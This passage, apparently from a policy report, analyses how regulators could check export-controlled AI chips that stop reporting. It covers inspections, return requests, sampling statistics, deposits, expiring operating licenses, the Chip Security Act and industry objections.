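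A declared air gap can hide an undeclared user even if the chip is where its owner says it is. Suppose an inspector visits an air-gapped site in Malaysia and all 1,000 chips sign a fresh challenge. The result would be the same whether the user was a Malaysian bank or a forbidden Chinese company that sends its data in on disks. Tech Policy Press makes a similar point about connected chips, with the example of a server in Singapore that could be used by a US company or an intermediary with ties to China.

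Measuring location more accurately would not distinguish the bank from the forbidden company, because both would be using the same chips in the same building. Avellar treats the use of computing power as a separate problem from location and proposes auditing how much capacity cloud providers supply to each customer. At an air-gapped site, the operator would hold most of those records, so an auditor would again depend on documents from the party under investigation.

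## Checking a silent chip, and making silence costly

When the documents about a silent chip fit several explanations, someone has to look for the chip itself. A regulator could start with a letter, which costs almost nothing, and send inspectors only if cheaper checks don't settle what happened to the chip. No agency follows such a sequence for AI chips today, but Avellar describes most of the checks involved.

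The ratings in the table below are Avellar's untested judgments of how hard each check is to evade. Avellar also proposes the 24 to 48 hours for returning a chip, and the other times are rough assumptions.

| Check | Time | Main cost | Avellar's rating | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written inquiry | Days to weeks | Staff time | Not rated | Clerical errors, known outages, forgotten filings |
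| Switching the chip on for a timed attestation | Hours to days | A technician and a free slot in a server | High | Whether a working chip is in storage where the owner says |
| Video directed by an auditor | A few hours, once scheduled | Staff time at both ends | Medium | Whether equipment with the right labels is in the building |
| Return of a named chip | 24–48 hours to ship it | Courier, secure storage, trained staff | High | Whether the owner can still get hold of the chip |
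| On-site inspection | Days to weeks | Inspectors' time and travel | High | Whether a stored or air-gapped chip is at the declared site |

The owner's answer to the letter determines which check comes next. If the company near Kuala Lumpur says that its eighth chip is in a storeroom, a technician can settle the matter in an afternoon by installing the chip in a connected server and having a landmark time its reply to a new random number. Avellar estimates that the whole ping system would cost under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Spread over only 100,000 chips, the landmarks would cost $25 to $125 per chip a year.

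If the chip can't connect to a network, the auditor can ask for a video tour. An employee carries the camera and follows instructions that the auditor improvises, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code. This makes it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. Because the camera shows only labels, the auditor could also read out a random number, have the chip sign it, and ask to see the signed reply on a screen. Fixed cameras are less useful after an alarm because they must be installed before the chip disappears.

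### Asking for the chip back

In a return request, the regulator names a chip by its serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it by an established courier to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Avellar proposes choosing chips at random and lending owners replacements from a reserve stock. The method would suit silent chips even better, since an owner can send in a spare from a storeroom without interrupting any work. The receiving offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognize fake chips, so Avellar suggests starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

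Avellar rates this check as highly as an on-site inspection, but CSET considers mail-in inspections less robust than pings. One weakness is that two days may be long enough to bring a chip back from abroad. A cargo plane covers the 2,500 km from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur in about three hours, so a smuggler whose customer cooperated might return one diverted chip in time. Returning 300 at once would be much harder, which is a reason to ask for several chips together.

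An honest owner may also be unable to comply. A classified site might not let hardware leave the building, and a chip that no longer starts cannot sign anything, even if it arrives on time.

### Visiting the site

Before an on-site inspection, the company would send its inventory, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the people who would meet the inspectors. The inspectors would then compare a random sample of serial numbers with those records. CSET recommends using physical inspections to follow up leads from pings, because pings cost less and scale better.

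The Congressional Budget Office expects an additional BIS employee to cost an average of $240,000 a year, or roughly $1,000 per working day. Sending two inspectors away for three days would cost about $6,000, and an assumed $4,000 for travel would bring the total to about $10,000. That is cheap for checking a batch of 1,000 missing chips but expensive for checking one.

The Chip Security Act would accept "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that the word allows predictable visits, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice so that owners can't remove incriminating equipment first. An owner whose chips have gone silent might instead use the warning to bring something in.

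None of these checks works on a shredded chip, so to verify a claim of destruction, the regulator needs to test the chip beforehand, while it can still reply. For a large batch, the regulator could test a random sample on the morning of the shredding.

### The Super Micro indictment

US prosecutors charged the three men in the Super Micro case, including an executive and a senior employee, in March 2026. Bloomberg Government describes one as a co-founder of the company and reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after the indictment.

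The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already shipped to China. If the allegation is true, the scheme defeated the most expensive check in the table. An inspector who counted the servers and read the stickers could have found no discrepancy. Avellar recommends checking the credentials of everyone present against names submitted in advance, testing whether the equipment runs, and looking for signs of tampering on the labels.

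Inspectors should also ask running chips for cryptographic replies, since a replica can't sign a fresh random number unless it holds a stolen key.

A more ambitious smuggler could hide a modem in the replica, forward the inspector's number to the real chip in China, and display the answer. Timing the reply would expose this. A signal takes at least 17 ms to travel 2,500 km and back, even at the speed of light in a vacuum, while a chip in the same room should answer in well under 1 ms, not counting the time it needs to compute the signature. The inspector would have to either know that computing time in advance or disconnect the server from every outside network and search it for a radio.

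### How many claims to check

A regulator can't visit every silent chip, but a fairly small random sample can show whether a large batch of claims contains many false ones. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the claims are false and that a check always exposes a false claim. One random check then misses with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false claim is

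P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the claims are false, 58 checks give just under a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, and 59 give just over. For large batches, size hardly matters, so 59 checks work about as well for 20,000 claims as for 2,000. Small batches need fewer checks. If five claims out of 100 are false, 45 checks give the same 95% chance.

| False claims in a large batch | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
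|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |

If each check exposes a false claim only half the time, for instance because smugglers can fake a video tour, the regulator needs 119 checks instead of 59 to find a 5% problem.

Many claims could still be false even if a regulator's checks find nothing wrong. After 59 clean checks, the regulator can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the claims are false, but if 4% of 20,000 claims were false, that would still be 800 chips. In the example fleet, about 1.1% of silent chips are diverted. At that rate, 59 checks would have only a 48% chance of finding at least one diverted chip, and a 95% chance would require 271 checks.

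The sample must be random, and the owner must not learn which chips are in it until the check begins. An owner who could choose the 59 chips to be inspected would choose ones they still have. The regulator should also decide in advance what happens if a single claim proves false. A smuggler can treat a fine for one chip as a business expense, but if one false claim triggers a check of the owner's whole inventory, the 59-chip sample could expose every other diverted chip as well.

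### A presumption against the holder

Sampling helps only if owners have a reason to cooperate. A smuggler who receives a return request can ignore it, and the regulator will still not know where the chip is. Several possible rules would penalize owners who don't respond.

One option is to presume that a silent chip has been diverted. O'Gara and colleagues suggest assuming the worst when a chip replies slowly, and a regulator could extend that rule to chips that don't reply at all. The owner would have, say, 60 days from the alarm to produce the chip or acceptable evidence of its fate before the presumption applied.

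How often the presumption would be wrong depends on how easily honest owners can clear themselves. The example fleet has 18,950 innocent silences and 220 diversions a year. Suppose honest owners can account for 98% of their silent chips, and smugglers get away with a false account for 10% of theirs. The presumption would then apply to 379 innocent chips and 198 diverted ones, so it would be wrong about two times in three. If honest owners could account for 99.5%, it would apply to only 95 innocent chips and the same 198 diverted ones, so it would be right about two times in three.

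Either result might justify a temporary hold on new purchases, but not a prison sentence. Avellar notes that BIS can already impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, whereas an arrest requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and often an extradition. A presumption would fit civil enforcement better than criminal prosecution, and it would have to exempt chips that owners destroyed before anyone told them to keep evidence.

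### Deposits and limits on new purchases

A fine does little to deter a shell company that plans to disappear. A deposit might, because the regulator would already have the money. In a hypothetical scheme, the buyer would pay a deposit on each chip and get it back when the chip's lawful end was established. Honest behavior pays better than diversion if

d × (q − r) > g

where *d* is the deposit, *q* is the chance of losing it after diverting a chip, *r* is the chance that an honest owner loses it by mistake, and *g* is the extra profit from diversion. If a forbidden buyer pays $5,000 more than a lawful one, *q* is 80% and *r* is 2%, the deposit has to exceed about $6,400. On 100,000 chips, that would tie up about $640 million. At 5% interest, owners would lose $320 per chip each year, or about 1% of the $31,000 price used earlier.

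The scheme depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. If smugglers could buy convincing destruction certificates and *q* fell to 20%, the deposit would have to be about $27,800, nearly the price of the chip.

Limits on new purchases would harm honest owners less. BIS could refuse further licenses to a company until it accounted for its silent chips. There are partial precedents. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS required applicants for one type of foreign data center authorization to be able to verify that their chips had stayed in the intended country, and named delay-based checks as a possible method. That authorization was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing and moved to rescind, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). CBS News reports that Nvidia's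 new safeguards also limit the types and quantities of chips that buyers abroad can receive.

A purchase limit works only if sellers follow it. Nvidia says that by the summer of 2025 it had put Megaspeed on a list of firms it would not do business with. But shipping records show that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed over the next eight months, according to a New York Times investigation republished in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Many customers buy through server makers, distributors and resellers, so a limit would have to bind those companies as well as Nvidia.

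Purchase limits hurt most when the owner wants to keep buying. A cloud company that expands every year would go to some trouble to find 20 missing chips, but the limits wouldn't affect a company set up to place a single order.

### Operating licenses that run out

Presumptions, deposits and purchase limits punish the owner but leave the diverted chip working. An expiring license would act on the chip itself. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which a signed license file lets one chip do a set amount of computing. A meter on the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles, the ticks that set the processor's pace. When the allowance is used up, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator loads a new license.

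The chip can check the license without a network connection. It stores the license provider's public key in memory that nobody can change, and uses the key to verify the license's signature. The license names the chip it belongs to, so an operator can't use it on another. Each new license also has a higher number than the one before, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last, so an operator can't reload an old license.

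Expiring licenses would remove most of what a smuggler gains from keeping a chip offline. Suppose a chip has four years of useful work left and is worth $10,000 to a forbidden buyer. If each license covers one month of full use and the buyer can't renew it, the buyer gets one month out of 48, worth about $210. Under a ping-based rule, the regulator learns that the chip has gone silent, but the buyer can still use it for all four years.

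But renewal would have to depend on a check, because the company that diverted the chip may still be its registered owner. It could request a license every month and email the file to China. The provider would need a timed reply or a recent inspection before issuing each license. A shorter license limits the loss if a check fails, but requires more checks.

A license that counts work would put little burden on honest owners of stored chips, since a chip that isn't running doesn't use up its license. Air-gapped sites would have more trouble. They could bring in licenses on a disk or through a one-way link, but they can't answer pings, so each renewal would depend on whatever substitute check the regulator accepted. If a late courier or inspector stopped 1,000 chips for a day, their owner would lose $48,000, assuming each chip earns $2 an hour. At a hospital or a defense ministry, a stoppage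 might do more serious harm than losing money, and a foreign government would have to accept that a US license provider could stop its computers by not renewing their licenses. A reserve license for emergencies would reduce the risk of a stoppage, but a smuggler could use the reserve too.

The technology isn't ready either. Intel already sells licenses that unlock features on some of its processors, but O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licensing AI chips as nascent. An attacker might tamper with the meter or bypass the part that slows the chip down. Chips without suitable protected memory and a secure meter could not use this design, so a licensing rule might leave out many of the chips that smugglers already have.

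### Kill switches and Representative Foster's bill

The Chip Security Act does not require this. The June 2026 text offered by Huizenga states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing means making a chip stop working outside a permitted area. An expiring license would also hinder a chip's functionality by design.

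The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which slightly overstates the wording. The clause limits what the act directs Commerce to do, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Whether those powers extend to operating licenses is a separate legal question.

Foster, an Illinois Democrat, wants to go further with a bill he plans to introduce in 2027, which would require a license to operate an advanced processor, Infobae reports. His party will control the House by then. In 2025 he already wanted to keep chips from starting if they lacked the proper export license, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, which called this much harder than finding a chip's location.

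The new bill's wording will matter a good deal for silent chips. According to Infobae, each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. If that means connecting to a network, a chip in an air-gapped Chinese data center would never have to verify anything. If a chip instead had to check its license every time it started, as in Foster's earlier plan, the requirement would apply offline too. If it also metered its work, it couldn't avoid the requirement by staying switched on.

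### Industry's objections

Nvidia has questioned whether the problem is large enough to need new rules. According to Infobae, the company told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. But most published objections concern false alarms, the burden on companies, and security.

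Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist writing in Tech Policy Press, argues that honest firms would spend time and money reporting false positives while smugglers kept operating through shell companies. AI Frontiers replies that an imperfect check can still give BIS an early signal and make smuggling riskier. Both can be right, depending on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm wastes an hour or two if it leads only to a request to switch the chip on, but it could stop a customer's work if it shuts the chip down. A well-chosen timeout and some time for repairs would keep the number of alarms down.

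A former congressman writing in Townhall recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising the fact. He fears that the burden of the requirements will make buyers of AI chips turn away from American products too, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that without verification the US would have to block sales to whole regions, which would push buyers toward China faster. Huizenga's text also connects security to easier exports by having Commerce consider looser rules for chips that carry a security mechanism. It would let Commerce waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness.

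The satellite comparison seems to be a weak argument against a ping, which leaves the buyer in full control of the chip. It is a much stronger argument against an expiring license, because a buyer who can be cut off has a good reason to look for another supplier.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the act's mandate on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year, but that mandate covers only requests for information from firms that don't need an export license. Duties attached to a license don't count as mandates under the relevant law, so the figure leaves out much of what exporters would pay for the mechanism itself. Tom's Hardware notes that two sources told Reuters Alphabet already uses similar tracking to protect its own AI chips from theft, which is some evidence that it is affordable.

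The security objection is that any tracking system gives hackers a new target. Hoefer warns that attackers could spoof or disable location signals, and that the data could reveal sensitive sites. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that pings would use attestation functions the chips already have, would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles, and could not read its data or switch it off. It also says the data would stay with companies unless they had credible evidence of a problem. This last claim fits the bill's earlier drafts better than the committee's text, under which even a failure to confirm a chip's status would be reported to BIS.

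The rest of the reply is fairly convincing for pings, but supporters of expiring licenses couldn't use it. Someone who stole the provider's signing key could issue unlimited licenses to smuggled chips. An attacker who kept the provider offline for longer than the licenses lasted could stop every chip that depended on them.

### Who would do the checking

BIS has little capacity for any of this. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar expects that even this would not give it enough resources for its duties. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Chip Security Act would add work for ten full-time employees, who would also have to write the regulations, process license applications and report to Congress.

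Companies have not filled the gap. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on its global trade compliance team, according to The Business Times. Avellar would have accredited private auditors do much of the work. CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS chooses one.

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly an inquiry can move. A Commerce Department official and Singaporean police questioned the company's chair in June 2025. According to New York Times reporting summarized by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated for months, until Nvidia's legal team contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department late that year. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after the questioning. A return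 request would have given the company two days to produce a chip.

Ten employees working 1,800 hours a year have 18,000 hours between them. The example fleet produces 19,170 long silences a year, so each silence would get about 56 minutes, even if the staff did nothing else. If filings and automatic attestations resolved 95% of the cases without an official's help, the remaining 960 or so would get almost 19 hours each. That is enough for a thorough inquiry and a video tour, but not for sending two inspectors to Malaysia for three days, which takes 48 working hours.
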